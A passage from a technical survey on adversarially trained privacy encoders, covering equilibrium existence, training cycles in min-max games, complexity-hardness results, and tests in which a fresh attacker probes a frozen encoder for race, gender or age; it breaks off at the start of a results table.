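If the predictor and the encoder each minimise $J$ separately, the game has exactly one equilibrium, at zero for all three players. If one player controls both, it can lower $J$ from 0 to −1 by moving to $\omega_1 = -1$, $\omega_2 = 1$. $J$ keeps falling as $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ move further apart, so this game has no equilibrium. A privacy defender controls both networks, so even a point where neither network can improve alone may be a poor choice.

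### A privacy game with two moves on each side

The toy game in which the encoder can only send a bit unchanged or reversed could arise from a real task. Suppose a service must sort photos into two piles, people with wigs and people without, but must not learn which pile is which. Half the people wear wigs, and the encoder sends one bit per photo. The two groups need different codes, so the encoder can only send the secret $S$ (whether the person wears a wig) or its opposite. The attacker can likewise read the code as $S$ or as its opposite. The table shows how often the attacker is right.

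| | Attacker reads the code as $S$ | Attacker reads it as the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder sends $S$ | 100% | 0% |
| Encoder sends the opposite | 0% | 100% |

In each of the four cells, one side can do better by switching its move. The encoder would switch where the attacker is right, and the attacker would switch where he is wrong, so the game has no equilibrium in fixed moves. The attacker is always right if he moves second and always wrong if he moves first. A Stackelberg solution does exist, and either encoder option achieves it because both have the same worst case, but it gives no privacy.

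The game has no equilibrium even if the attacker can answer with probabilities. If the attacker assigns a probability $w$ above one half to the code being $S$, the encoder gains by sending the opposite. If $w$ is below one half, the encoder gains by sending $S$. If $w$ is exactly one half, the encoder has no reason to change, but the attacker can lower his loss from 0.693 towards 0 by shifting $w$ towards whichever of its two options the encoder is using.

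Continuous moves do not guarantee an equilibrium either. *STON'R Converges to First-Order Nash Equilibria of Multiplayer Games* (2026) gives an example in which two players each pick a number between 0 and 1. The first wants $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ to be large and the second wants it to be small. Here $x_1$ can stand for the encoder's setting and $x_2$ for the attacker's guess at it. If the guess is wrong, the attacker gains by moving closer, and if it is exact, the encoder gains by moving away, so there is not even a local Nash equilibrium. But when the two numbers are equal, the slope $2(x_1 - x_2)$ is zero for both players, so training that follows slopes could stop at a point where the attacker's guess is exact.

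### Randomising in secret

The encoder does better if it chooses at random. Suppose that for each batch it sends $S$ with probability $p$ and the opposite otherwise, and the attacker reads the code as $S$ with probability $q$. The attacker is then right with probability $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. At $p = \tfrac12$ this is 50% for every $q$. If $q$ is also $\tfrac12$, neither side gains by changing its odds. A random choice among moves is a *mixed strategy*, and this pair of strategies is a mixed equilibrium.

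The encoder's coin toss is an old trick in cryptography. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Information-Flow Control via Protocol Composition*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2018) describe a protocol in which each participant tosses a fair coin and announces the XOR of the coin and a secret bit. They call it "essential" that the attacker never learns the result of the toss, because an attacker who sees the coin can again recover the secret bit every time.

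One of their own examples shows how much the order of moves and the secrecy of the choice each matter. A defender picks one of two versions of a program that processes a secret bit, and an attacker picks one of the program's inputs. The attacker's chance of naming the bit is:

| | Input 0 | Input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Version 1 | 100% | 67% |

An attacker who knows the version can always pick the input that reveals the bit, and a defender who knows the input can pick a version that limits the attacker's success rate to 67% or less. If they choose independently, the defender should choose between the versions at random. If the attacker finds out afterwards which version ran, the defender does best by using version 0 two times in five, and the attacker succeeds 80% of the time. If the attacker never finds out, the defender does best by using version 0 four times in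 seven, and the attacker succeeds 71% of the time.

A frozen, published encoder lacks this protection because it makes the same choice every time. The attacker installs the app, encodes a photo of someone he knows wears a wig, and sees which option the encoder uses. An encoder that chooses at random for each batch is also vulnerable, since one photo with a known answer reveals the option used for the whole batch. Choosing at random for each photo would stop this, but the service could then no longer sort the photos unless it also knew the choices. Sharing the choices with the service amounts to encryption, which doesn't protect users when the service is the attacker.

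An encoder that adds fresh random noise on the phone plays a mixed strategy. Huang and colleagues' Gaussian defences work this way. The attacker may know the noise distribution, as long as he never learns the individual draws.

Mixed Nash equilibria exist under mild conditions, while equilibria in fixed moves may not. Every finite game has a mixed equilibrium, and Irving Glicksberg's theorem extends this to games with a continuous payoff and closed, bounded sets of moves. *DUEL* (2026), a paper on training two models against each other, applies the theorem to neural networks and notes that weight decay and gradient clipping keep the weights within bounds in practice. Oliehoek and colleagues reach the same result by noting that a computer stores weights with finite precision, so the number of possible networks is finite, though enormous. In this finite game, every local mixed equilibrium is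 a true equilibrium, because a player with a better response can move towards it by playing it slightly more often.

But the players still have to find those better responses. Oliehoek and colleagues' algorithm keeps a growing list of networks for each side, calculates the best mix of each list, and trains a new network for each side against the opponent's mix. It stops when neither new network does better. They call the result a resource-bounded equilibrium, meaning that neither side can find a better response within its own computing budget. A privacy defender who used this method would have to deploy several encoders and secretly pick one at random for each release. The equilibrium would also hold only for the simulated attacker's computing budget, and a real attacker may have a larger one.

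### Image generators with no equilibrium

Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, proved that well-known GAN designs can also lack an equilibrium in fixed moves. In a GAN, a generator turns random noise into fake samples, and a discriminator scores how real each sample looks. Their theorem takes a simple case where the real data follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with the same spread $\sigma > 1$ in every direction. The generator takes noise $z$ with a spread of 1 and outputs $Wz + u$, where $W$ scales the noise and $u$ shifts it. $W$ is limited to a scaling factor of at most 1 in any direction, much as regularisation limits the generator in real GANs. The fake samples therefore always have a smaller spread than the real data.

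Under these conditions, the theorem rules out a Nash equilibrium for three kinds of GAN:

- the original GAN and a family of relatives, if the discriminator can be any function and the noise has as many dimensions as the data
- the second-order Wasserstein GAN, which measures the cost of moving the fake samples onto the real ones by squared distance (with a quadratic discriminator, it has no local Nash equilibrium either)
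- the ordinary Wasserstein GAN, which uses plain distance, for data with one dimension

The proof uses the fact that in an equilibrium the discriminator must be the best response to the generator. Because the fake samples are bunched too tightly, the best discriminator has a bowl-shaped score function, which gives higher scores to points far from the centre, where fakes are too rare. If this function is held fixed, the generator can always gain by changing $u$, which is unbounded, so no generator is a best response to its own best discriminator.

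In the one-dimensional second-order Wasserstein GAN with $\sigma = 2$, the best generator has $W = 1$ and $u = 0$, and the best discriminator against it gives a fake sample $x$ the score $x^2/2$. If the discriminator stays fixed and the generator shifts all its samples by 10, the generator's objective improves from 0.5 to −49.5, but the true cost of moving the fakes onto the real data, which the game is meant to minimise, rises from 0.5 to 50.5.

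Equilibria exist in other cases. If some generator can reproduce the data exactly, it forms an equilibrium with a discriminator that gives every sample the same score. Farnia and Ozdaglar also reverse their setting, so that the data have a spread below 1 and the generator cannot shrink the noise. The fakes are then too spread out, and the best discriminator gives higher scores near the centre, so a generator that shifts its samples away from it does worse. Both kinds of Wasserstein GAN in the theorem have an equilibrium in this reversed setting.

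Even when the generator can match the true distribution, the game may have no equilibrium if the data are finite. Zhang (2022) shows this in *On the Nash equilibrium of moment-matching GANs for stationary Gaussian processes*. With one natural family of discriminators, there is almost surely no equilibrium. The best discriminator picks the single direction in which real and fake samples differ most. If that discriminator is held fixed, the generator can remove the difference in that direction, although some mismatch always remains in others. With a family of discriminators that matches the symmetry of the data, an equilibrium exists and is unique.

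Farnia and Ozdaglar also trained three standard GANs on handwritten digits and on photographs of celebrities, for 200,000 generator steps each. They then froze the discriminator and trained the generator alone for 10,000 more steps. At an equilibrium, this could not have lowered the generator's objective. In all six runs the objective fell rapidly, and the images lost their quality completely. GANs that produce good images can evidently end training somewhere other than a local equilibrium. The experiment does not show whether those games had an equilibrium elsewhere.

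### What carries over to encoders

The theorem is about image generators and doesn't directly cover encoders, but its main step also works in a simple privacy game. Suppose the simulated attacker is linear, so it computes $w \cdot z + b$ and squashes the result into a probability for a yes-or-no secret. Suppose also that the encoder can add the same shift to every representation, which the predictor can undo without loss on the task. If $w$ is not zero, the encoder can shift all representations along $w$ until the attacker confidently answers "yes" for everyone. As the shift grows, the attacker's loss on people whose answer is "no" grows without limit, so the encoder always has a better move.

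In an equilibrium, therefore, $w$ must be zero, so the attacker ignores the representation. The defender's best response to such an attacker is the encoder with the lowest task loss. So this game has an equilibrium only if an encoder with the lowest task loss also gives linear attackers nothing to use. That is possible when the task and the secret are independent, as in Roy and Boddeti's example of age and gender. With their related pair, beards and gender, an encoder that best detects beards will normally reveal something about gender, and then there is no equilibrium. A defender could block the shift by limiting the size of the representation, so the argument does not cover every design.

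*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) gives conditions under which training is guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium between two-layer networks. The networks must be wide enough and start from suitable weights, and the game must have a hidden convex structure, meaning roughly that it is convex-concave in the networks' outputs, though not in their weights. A privacy game may not have that structure, because the attacker takes the encoder's output as input, and a fixed attacker's loss need not be convex in that output. The wig game has no equilibrium in fixed moves, so no such result can apply to it.

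The frozen-discriminator experiment carries over less well to privacy. It measures whether the generator, which corresponds to the encoder, could still gain against a fixed opponent, but an encoder that could still gain would be no threat to the user. The relevant test for privacy freezes the encoder and trains a fresh attacker.

### Aiming for the Stackelberg solution instead

Jin and colleagues argue that a Nash equilibrium is the wrong target for GANs and for training against altered images, which would make its absence matter less. Nash equilibria describe games in which both players choose at the same time, but in these settings one player commits and the other responds. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend the Stackelberg solution, and *Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems* (2023) likewise treats the order of moves as crucial. The argument applies at least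 as well to privacy, where the real attacker moves last.

An example from Jin and colleagues shows how the two targets differ. The defender chooses $x$ to lower $-x^2 + 5xy - y^2$, and the attacker chooses $y$ to raise it. The point $(0,0)$ is not a Nash equilibrium, because with $y$ fixed at 0 the defender gains by moving $x$ in either direction. But if the attacker responds to the defender's choice, its best move is $y = 2.5x$, which brings the value to $5.25x^2$. That value is lowest at $x = 0$, so $x = 0$ is the defender's best choice.

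Jin and colleagues show that the Stackelberg solution can lie at a point where the gradient is not zero. Their example is $0.2xy - \cos y$, with both variables limited to a range around zero. The defender's best choice is $x = 0$, where the attacker has two equally good responses, $y = \pi$ and $y = -\pi$. The defender would lower $x$ against the first and raise it against the second, so training against only one of them pushes the defender away from the solution. A privacy defender could face the same problem if several attackers do equally well against the best encoder.

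Jin and colleagues also define a local version of the equilibrium, in which the defender makes a small move and the attacker answers with a small move that may be larger than the defender's. Some games lack even this local equilibrium, and a fresh attacker is not limited to small moves.

Farnia and Ozdaglar's own proposal lies between the Nash and Stackelberg solutions. In their *proximal equilibrium*, the second player may respond to a change by the first, but pays a price for moving far. In privacy terms, the objective becomes

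$$V^{\text{prox}}(d, a) = \max_{a'} \; V(d, a') - \frac{\kappa}{2}\,\|a' - a\|^2$$

and a proximal equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this new game. The distance $\|a'-a\|$ compares what the two attackers compute, not their weights. When $\kappa$ is very large, the attacker cannot afford to move, and the definition reduces to the ordinary Nash equilibrium. At $\kappa = 0$, moving is free and the result is the Stackelberg solution. Lowering $\kappa$ never removes an equilibrium and may add some. Whatever the value of $\kappa$, a proximal equilibrium always gives the first player a Stackelberg solution.

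Farnia and Ozdaglar proved that, under some further assumptions, the best generator in a Wasserstein GAN forms a proximal equilibrium with its best discriminator. They then repeated their experiment with $\kappa = 0.1$, letting the discriminator take 50 training steps in response to each change in the generator. This time the objective and the images changed little in five of the six runs. In the sixth, the objective fell about a third as far as before.

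The wig game has no proximal equilibrium for any $\kappa$ above zero. Whenever the encoder switches, the attacker is penalized for following, so the encoder always gains by switching. In the experiments, too, the discriminator started its 50 steps from its old weights and was penalized for moving away from them. An attacker who trains from scratch on a frozen encoder faces no such penalty.

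## Theory: why training may not reach an equilibrium that exists

Training can miss an equilibrium even in a very simple privacy game. Suppose the secret $s$ is $+1$ if the user of the hair-colour app wears a wig and $-1$ if not, each with equal chance. The encoder releases the single number $z = \theta s$, where $\theta$ is how strongly the code carries the secret. The simulated attacker multiplies the code by its own weight $w$ and squashes the product into a probability that $s = +1$. Its loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-\theta w})$, which for small weights is close to $0.693 - \tfrac12\theta w$. Apart from a constant and a factor of one half, the two sides are fighting over

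$$f(\theta, w) = \theta w$$

The encoder minimizes $f$ and the attacker maximizes it. The only equilibrium is $\theta = 0$, $w = 0$. If $w$ is not zero, the encoder can lower $f$ by moving $\theta$ in the direction opposite to $w$'s sign, and if $\theta$ is not zero, the attacker can raise $f$ by moving $w$ in the direction of $\theta$'s sign. At $\theta = 0$ the code is always zero and reveals nothing. At any other value, however small, some attacker recovers the secret correctly every time. The objective is linear in each player's weight, so it avoids the non-convexity in $\theta$ or non-concavity in $w$ that can rule out an equilibrium in other games.

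### Circling the equilibrium

In gradient descent-ascent with step size $\eta$, both sides move at once:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta w, \qquad w' = w + \eta\theta$$

Squaring both and adding gives $\theta'^2 + w'^2 = (1+\eta^2)(\theta^2 + w^2)$, so every step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. With $\eta = 0.1$ the distance grows by half a percent per step, and after 1,000 steps the pair is about 145 times as far away as when it started. A smaller step size only slows the drift: 10,000 steps at $\eta = 0.01$ leave the pair 1.65 times as far away. *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026) notes that the equilibrium of this game is unstable for every pair of constant step sizes, so letting one side take larger steps does not help. Training with a gradient reversal layer updates both sides at once, so it has this problem.

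Alternating steps do better, but they still do not converge to the equilibrium. The attacker moves first and the encoder responds to the updated attacker, so $w' = w + \eta\theta$ and then $\theta' = \theta - \eta w'$. Expanding the squares shows that $\theta^2 + w^2 + \eta\theta w$ never changes. With $\eta = 0.1$, the pair follows a slightly flattened circle around the equilibrium, with a distance from it that varies by about 5%, and completes a lap about every 63 steps. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) proved in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* that both sides' strategies stay bounded and cycle when they alternate in this way.

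They also proved that a player who uses the method has bounded regret, whatever the opponent does. Regret is how much worse the player did over the whole run than it would have done with the best single fixed move. This bound is useful when performance in every round matters, but a privacy defender releases the encoder from one point in training.

Extra-gradient, an older method, looks one step ahead. Each side takes a trial step, measures its gradient there, and then uses that gradient to move from its original position. In this game the method does converge:

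| Method | Effect on the distance per step | Distance after 1,000 steps at $\eta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous steps | multiplied by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ | 145 times the starting distance |
| Alternating steps | no lasting change | within about 5% of the starting distance |
| Extra-gradient | multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\eta^2+\eta^4}$ | 1/145 of the starting distance |

The circling is easy to miss from the attacker's loss. $\theta w$ is positive for half of each lap and negative for the other half, so for a small circle the average loss stays close to 0.693, the chance value. But $\theta$ will almost certainly be nonzero when the defender freezes the encoder, and a newly trained attacker will then recover the secret from every photo.

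### Cycles that better algorithms do not escape

Extra-gradient's success in the $\theta w$ game does not carry over to games that are only slightly different. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The Limits of Min-Max Optimization Algorithms*, studied a wide family of methods whose step sizes shrink over time, including gradient descent-ascent, extra-gradient, their alternating versions, and schedules with a fixed number of attacker steps per encoder step, such as the five-to-one ratio common in training GANs. All of these methods eventually follow the same continuous flow, in which both sides move along their gradients at once. In the $\theta w$ game, the flow runs in circles, so small differences between methods decide whether a run spirals in or out. Most games do not have such circular flows. If the flow has a cycle that attracts nearby paths, and the run starts near it with small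 enough steps, every method in the family ends up on that cycle with high probability.

Hsieh and colleagues' first example adds a small term to the game:

$$\theta w + \varepsilon\left(\tfrac12 w^2 - \tfrac14 w^4\right)$$

The extra term pushes the attacker's weight away from zero when its size is below 1 and back towards zero when its size is above 1. Averaged over a lap of radius $r$, the two effects cancel at $r^2 = 4/3$, which gives a cycle with a radius of about 1.15. Paths that start inside the cycle move out to it, and paths that start outside move in. Neither method could stop at any point on the cycle. Hsieh and colleagues plotted extra-gradient with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and it ended up on the cycle too.

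This game has no Nash equilibrium, because $w = 0$ is no longer the attacker's best answer to $\theta = 0$. But a slightly different term gives a game that has both an equilibrium and a trap:

$$\theta w - \varepsilon\left(\tfrac12 w^2 - 0.55\,w^4 + \tfrac16 w^6\right)$$

The bracket is now a penalty on the attacker's weight, and it is positive for every $w$ except zero. So $\theta = 0$, $w = 0$ is a true Nash equilibrium. For small $\varepsilon$, the same averaging gives two cycles, with radii of about 0.97 and 1.30. Runs that start inside the inner cycle spiral into the equilibrium, but runs that start anywhere outside it end up circling at the outer radius forever, and the encoder keeps leaking the secret.

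Hsieh and colleagues also tried remedies their theorem does not cover. Adaptive methods such as Adam, the usual choice for training GANs, failed on their examples, and some of these methods drifted towards solutions where the attacker commits first, which is the wrong order of moves. The average of the weights over the whole run can settle at a point where neither side's gradient is zero.

The examples have only one variable per side, and Hsieh and colleagues leave open whether such cycles occur in large-scale training. Their theorem also excludes algorithms that can call on a best response, so it does not cover a defender who fully retrains the attacker before every encoder step, as Hamm's minimax filter requires.

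### Changing the encoder's objective

Roy and Boddeti keep the algorithm but change the encoder's objective. The encoder raises the entropy (uncertainty) of the attacker's output, whereas in the ordinary game (their likelihood version) it raises the attacker's loss.

In the $\theta w$ game, this stops the circling. The attacker's output is most uncertain when $\theta w = 0$. For small weights, the encoder's gradient moves $\theta$ at a rate of $-\tfrac14\theta w^2$, which always points towards zero. While any signal remains, the attacker keeps increasing the size of its weight, which strengthens the pull. Training settles at $\theta = 0$ with a nonzero attacker weight. The likelihood encoder would instead push $\theta$ past zero to make the attacker confidently wrong, and the circling would resume.

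Roy and Boddeti's own analysis is less conclusive. They replace the flow near a stationary point (where every gradient is zero) with its linear approximation and examine the eigenvalues. If all the real parts are negative, small displacements shrink and the point is stable. They also state that a real part of zero makes the point unstable, but the linear approximation cannot determine stability in that case. The flows $\dot{x} = -x^3$ and $\dot{x} = x^3$ both have the eigenvalue zero at $x = 0$, yet the first returns to zero and the second moves away from it. In the $\theta w$ game the eigenvalues are $\pm i$, with real part zero, and the path stays at a constant distance from the equilibrium.

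The comparison of the two objectives comes from plots of a toy game in which the encoder, the predictor and the attacker have one weight each. When the predictor's weight is zero, training with the likelihood objective circles the stationary point without reaching it, while training with the entropy objective converges. Both converge when the encoder's weight is zero, or when the attacker squares the code instead of multiplying it by a weight.

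The toy game has four training samples, one for each combination of a yes-or-no task label and a yes-or-no secret, and all four have the same input, $x = 1$. The code therefore cannot reveal the secret, whatever the weights are, and the attacker's best answer is 50%. The entropy encoder is also trained to make the attacker answer 50%, so their objectives agree and convergence is expected. The plots are not evidence that training converges when the input contains information about the secret.

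Neither objective helps if the simulated attacker is weak. For instance, the linear attacker's output on the XOR code already has maximum entropy. Experiments are needed to determine whether entropy training protects a secret from stronger attackers.

### How hard the search is in the worst case

Some other algorithm might avoid all of these cycles, and complexity theorists have studied whether any could do so for every smooth game. In *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) showed that even deciding whether a game has an approximate equilibrium is NP-hard. They and later researchers therefore studied a much weaker goal, finding an approximate stationary point. This is a pair of moves at which neither side, judging by its own gradient and staying within the limits on its moves, can improve its objective by more than a small tolerance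 $\varepsilon$. Such a point always exists if the moves lie in a closed, bounded, convex region.

Most of the results use a complexity class called PPAD, which is defined by a search problem. Suppose $2^{100}$ numbered points are joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out, and a small program computes the next and previous point for any given point. Given one point where a line begins, the task is to find another endpoint. One exists because the line has to stop somewhere, but following the arrows to it could take an astronomical number of steps. PPAD contains every problem that translates into this search. A problem is PPAD-hard if the search translates into it, so a fast algorithm for any PPAD-hard problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD. A PPAD-hard problem that is also in PPAD is called PPAD-complete. Computing a Nash equilibrium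 of an ordinary two-player game, in which one side's gain need not be the other's loss, is PPAD-complete, and nobody knows a fast method for it.

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding an approximate local equilibrium is PPAD-complete. At such a point, neither side can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by moving a distance of at most $\delta$, where $\delta$ is small relative to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Without any assumption about PPAD, they also proved that an algorithm that sees only the objective's values and gradients needs a number of queries exponential in at least one of the dimension, the precision $1/\varepsilon$, the objective's steepness, and its curvature.

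In ordinary minimisation, by contrast, gradient descent reaches an approximate local minimum after a number of queries proportional to the curvature divided by $\varepsilon$, because each step lowers the function by at least some minimum amount and the function cannot fall forever. A min-max game has no quantity that every step must lower, because the attacker's step can undo the encoder's progress.

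These theorems apply to games with coupled constraints, in which the moves open to one side depend on what the other side has chosen. In privacy training, the encoder's range of weights does not depend on the attacker's. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) proves PPAD-hardness for coupled games whose objectives are quadratic in one side's variables and linear in the other's. Efficient algorithms exist for such objectives when each side has its own constraints, so the hardness in these games comes from the coupling.

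*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, February 2026) proves that finding an approximate stationary point is still PPAD-hard without coupled constraints, when each side picks a point in its own box $[0,1]^d$. Unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm, no method can find such a point in time polynomial in the dimension and $1/\varepsilon$. This setting matches a privacy game in which each network's weights have fixed limits. The proof uses an objective function built to encode a logic circuit, so that any stationary point would solve either the circuit or a second PPAD-hard problem embedded in it.

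In May 2026, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues proved in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* that, for games on the same boxes, any algorithm that uses only values and gradients needs a number of queries exponential in the dimension, even when $1/\varepsilon$ grows only polynomially with the dimension. The bound holds even with unlimited computing time between queries, so it doesn't depend on whether PPAD has fast algorithms. Every form of gradient descent-ascent uses only gradients, so none can be fast on every such game.

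In June, two groups independently showed that the problem is hard even for simple objectives. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves PPAD-hardness for quadratic objectives in which no variable is squared and each variable appears in at most three terms. The $\theta w$ game is also quadratic, but it has only one variable per side. In the hard games, variables on the same side are multiplied together, so the objective is neither convex in the encoder's variables nor concave in the attacker's.

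Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* by treating each side as a team whose members share a goal but cannot coordinate perfectly. Finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with only two players on each side. For several players against one, earlier work had shown the problem to be hard only when the required precision is exponentially fine. That easier case resembles an encoder and predictor facing a single attacker, but it does not directly cover them because it assumes that each player chooses probabilities over a finite list of moves. A network whose own weights multiply one another behaves more like a team.

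The most recent result covers the smallest possible game, in which each side chooses a single number between 0 and 1. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, October 2026) proves that a deterministic algorithm needs on the order of $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ queries, which is about a thousand, up to a constant factor, when $\varepsilon$ is one in a million. It also proves that the problem is hard for CLS, a class inside PPAD that captures finding stationary points in ordinary minimisation. This barrier is much weaker than those in high dimensions. Unless CLS has fast algorithms, it rules out methods whose running time grows only with the number of digits of precision, but a search over a fine grid would still be feasible.

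### Where convergence is guaranteed

All of this concerns games that are difficult on both sides. If the attacker's problem is concave, meaning that any weighted average of two attackers scores at least as high as the same weighted average of their scores, the game is tractable even when the encoder is a deep network. A linear attacker with the usual cross-entropy loss meets this condition.

Pan, Zheng and Li (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic First-Order Oracle Complexity for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization*, settled how many gradient queries such games require. They assume a smooth objective, a bounded set of attackers, and exact gradients rather than estimates from small batches. They distinguish two targets. At a game-stationary point, neither side can improve by following its own gradient. At an optimization-stationary point, the encoder is stationary against the strongest attacker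 in the class. This second target is defined on a slightly smoothed version of $\phi$, the function that the Stackelberg solution minimises, because $\phi$ can have kinks.

Pan and colleagues proved that the minimum number of queries grows as $\varepsilon^{-5/2}$ for game-stationary points and as $\varepsilon^{-3}$ for stationary points of $\phi$, and they gave an algorithm that achieves both rates. Making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller therefore takes about 316 times as many queries for the first target and 1,000 times as many for the second. A privacy defender needs a stationary point of $\phi$. Even at such a point, the encoder may be far from the minimum of $\phi$.

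A linear attacker represents real attackers poorly, as the XOR code shows. A defender can enlarge the class of attackers without losing concavity by giving the attacker extra inputs that are fixed functions of the code. For the XOR code, adding the product $z_1 z_2$ is enough, because the secret equals $z_1 + z_2 - 2z_1z_2$. But the defender has to choose these functions in advance, and an encoder could hide the secret in the XOR of more bits. Recovering it would then require products of more numbers, and a list of every possible product doubles in length with each extra number in the code. An attacker that trains its own hidden layers finds the right combination itself, but its optimization problem is no longer concave.

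Two recent methods work without concavity, under other conditions. *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex—Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods* (Dong, Yao and Zhang, 2026) turns the game back into a minimisation. The method measures how much the attacker could still gain by moving from its current weights, with a penalty for moving. This gap is zero only when the attacker's gradient is zero. The method adds a large multiple of the gap to the objective and minimises the sum over both players' weights. Because both players now reduce the same function, gradient descent cannot circle. It reaches a game-stationary point in a number of iterations that grows as $\varepsilon^{-2}$, the usual rate for minimisation.

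The method requires the pairs at which the sum is below a certain value to lie within a bounded region. It also requires the attacker's gradient to change at a definite rate near the attacker's stationary points. The second condition holds if the attacker's matrix of second derivatives has no zero eigenvalue at those points, meaning that the objective is not flat in any direction there.

Hu and Simchi-Levi's algorithm seeks a version of Jin and colleagues' local equilibrium, which is closer to what a defender wants. It combines gradient steps with random trials, in which the attacker tries a nearby move and keeps it if it improves the objective by more than a set margin. This lets the attacker leave points where its gradient is zero but a better move is close by. The algorithm converges to such an equilibrium with probability one if at least one exists and every stationary point of the game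 is nondegenerate (no flat direction in both players' weights together).

Ordinary neural networks do not satisfy this condition. In a network with rectified units, like the two-unit network that breaks the XOR code, you can double the weights going into a hidden unit and halve the weight coming out without changing what the network computes. Every stationary point that uses such a unit therefore lies on a curve of equivalent points, along which the objective is flat. A penalty on large weights can remove this kind of flatness, but the defender would then have to show that no other kind remains. Hu and Simchi-Levi also prove convergence from a nearby start, which requires only the target itself to be nondegenerate.

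### What the theorems leave open

The hardness results are worst-case results. They show that no fast algorithm can solve some smooth games, and the proofs build those games from logic circuits and similar puzzles. Nobody has shown that the game between a face encoder and its simulated attacker resembles them. Worst-case theory is also pessimistic about ordinary deep learning. Bernasconi and colleagues' paper on queries notes that no efficient method can find the global minimum of a general nonconvex function, yet gradient descent routinely trains useful networks. Training in a particular privacy game may well converge, but no general theorem can assure the defender of that in advance.

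Even if training converges to a stationary point, the attacker there need not be the strongest one. In an example from Dong and colleagues, an attacker chooses a label $u$ between −5 and 5 to maximize the error of a prediction $x$, where the error is $\tfrac12(x-u)^2$ plus a term that depends only on $x$. At $x = 0$ and $u = 0$, both gradients are zero and the error is 0. This is the attacker's worst choice of $u$ for that prediction, since moving to either end of its range would raise the error to 12.5.

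Training can even be drawn to such a point. Hsieh and colleagues give a second example, in which a stationary point attracts nearby runs. The encoder's variable is about 0.08 there and the attacker's about 0.41. They describe this point as the desirable solution, but if the encoder stays there, the attacker can raise the objective from about −0.03 to 0.27 by moving its variable to 1.32. The encoder's pull towards the point is strong enough to keep both variables near it, even though the attacker would do better by moving in either direction.

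A neural attacker can also get stuck because its hidden units stop responding. A rectified unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If the encoder shifts its codes so that every hidden unit in the simulated attacker receives a negative input for every photo, the attacker's output no longer depends on the code. Its hidden weights get no gradient, so it cannot recover. Its loss stays at the chance value and it sends no gradient back to the encoder, which then trains only for the task. Once the task loss levels off, training is stationary, and the encoder may be leaking as much as one with no privacy training. A fresh attacker starts with new random weights, so some of its units respond to the code and it can learn to read the secret.

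## Experiments on hidden attributes: training a fresh attacker on the frozen encoder

No theorem establishes whether a particular training run has produced a safe encoder, so the practical check is to train a fresh attacker on the frozen encoder. In most published experiments on attributes such as race, gender or identity, the fresh attacker recovered far more information about the attribute than the simulated attacker had, although a few defences withstood it.

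### How the test works

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PASS*, describe the test in a form that applies to any defence and call it the Probing Attack. Against the hair-colour app, it has five steps:

1. Freeze the encoder and discard the simulated attacker.
2. Run photos of known people through the encoder, and store each representation with the person's name.
3. Set some of these pairs aside. On the rest, train a new classifier, starting from random weights, to predict the name from the representation.
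4. Continue until accuracy on the pairs set aside stops rising.
5. Compare that accuracy with what an attacker could achieve without seeing the representation.

The fourth step can take a long time. Pittaluga and colleagues trained each classifier until its accuracy levelled off, then cut the learning rate (the size of each training step) to a tenth and trained until it levelled off again. Classifiers that saw the original photographs all passed 90% accuracy within 20,000 training steps. Those attacking the defended encoders needed between 1 million and 4.5 million steps to finish, so stopping early would have overstated the privacy.

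An attacker can vary the test in several ways, and each exploits a different weakness in the defender's training.

| What the attacker changes | The weakness it exploits |
|---|---|
| Starting weights | The simulated attacker may have got stuck, or may have been chasing an encoder that kept moving |
| Size of the network | The encoder only had to defeat patterns that a network of the simulated attacker's size can find |
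| Training time and learning rate | The simulated attacker had only a few steps to adjust to each new version of the encoder |
| Data | The encoder may hide the secret well only in the records it trained on |
| The question | The encoder learned to resist one question about the secret, and other questions may have easier answers |

### Race, gender and age in tweets

A result in Elazar and Goldberg's *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) made the fresh attacker a standard check. They noted that a recent paper on private text representations had reported only the simulated attacker's accuracy, and they tested whether that number was reliable.

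Elazar and Goldberg's encoder was a recurrent network that reads a tweet word by word and outputs a list of numbers. It was trained either to tell positive tweets from negative ones, using emojis (which were then deleted) as the labels, or to tell whether a tweet mentioned another user. The hidden attributes were the author's race, gender and age group, each with two values. The race labels came from an earlier dataset, where they were inferred from the author's location and choice of words, so the language in this data predicts the label unusually well. Elazar and Goldberg balanced the data so that guessing is right 50% of the time.

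They trained the encoder with a gradient reversal layer against a simulated attacker with one hidden layer. On the sentiment task, the simulated attacker's accuracy on race soon fell to around 50% and stayed there. After 50 passes over the data it was 49.0%. They then froze the encoder and trained a fresh attacker with the same design on the same tweets, and it reached 56.0%. It differed only in having new starting weights and a target that no longer moved. (They put the gap at 5.0 points, which fits counting 49.0% as 51.0%, since an attacker can reverse its answers.)

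The table gives the fresh attacker's accuracy in all four settings, with and without the defence.

| Task | Secret | No defence | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
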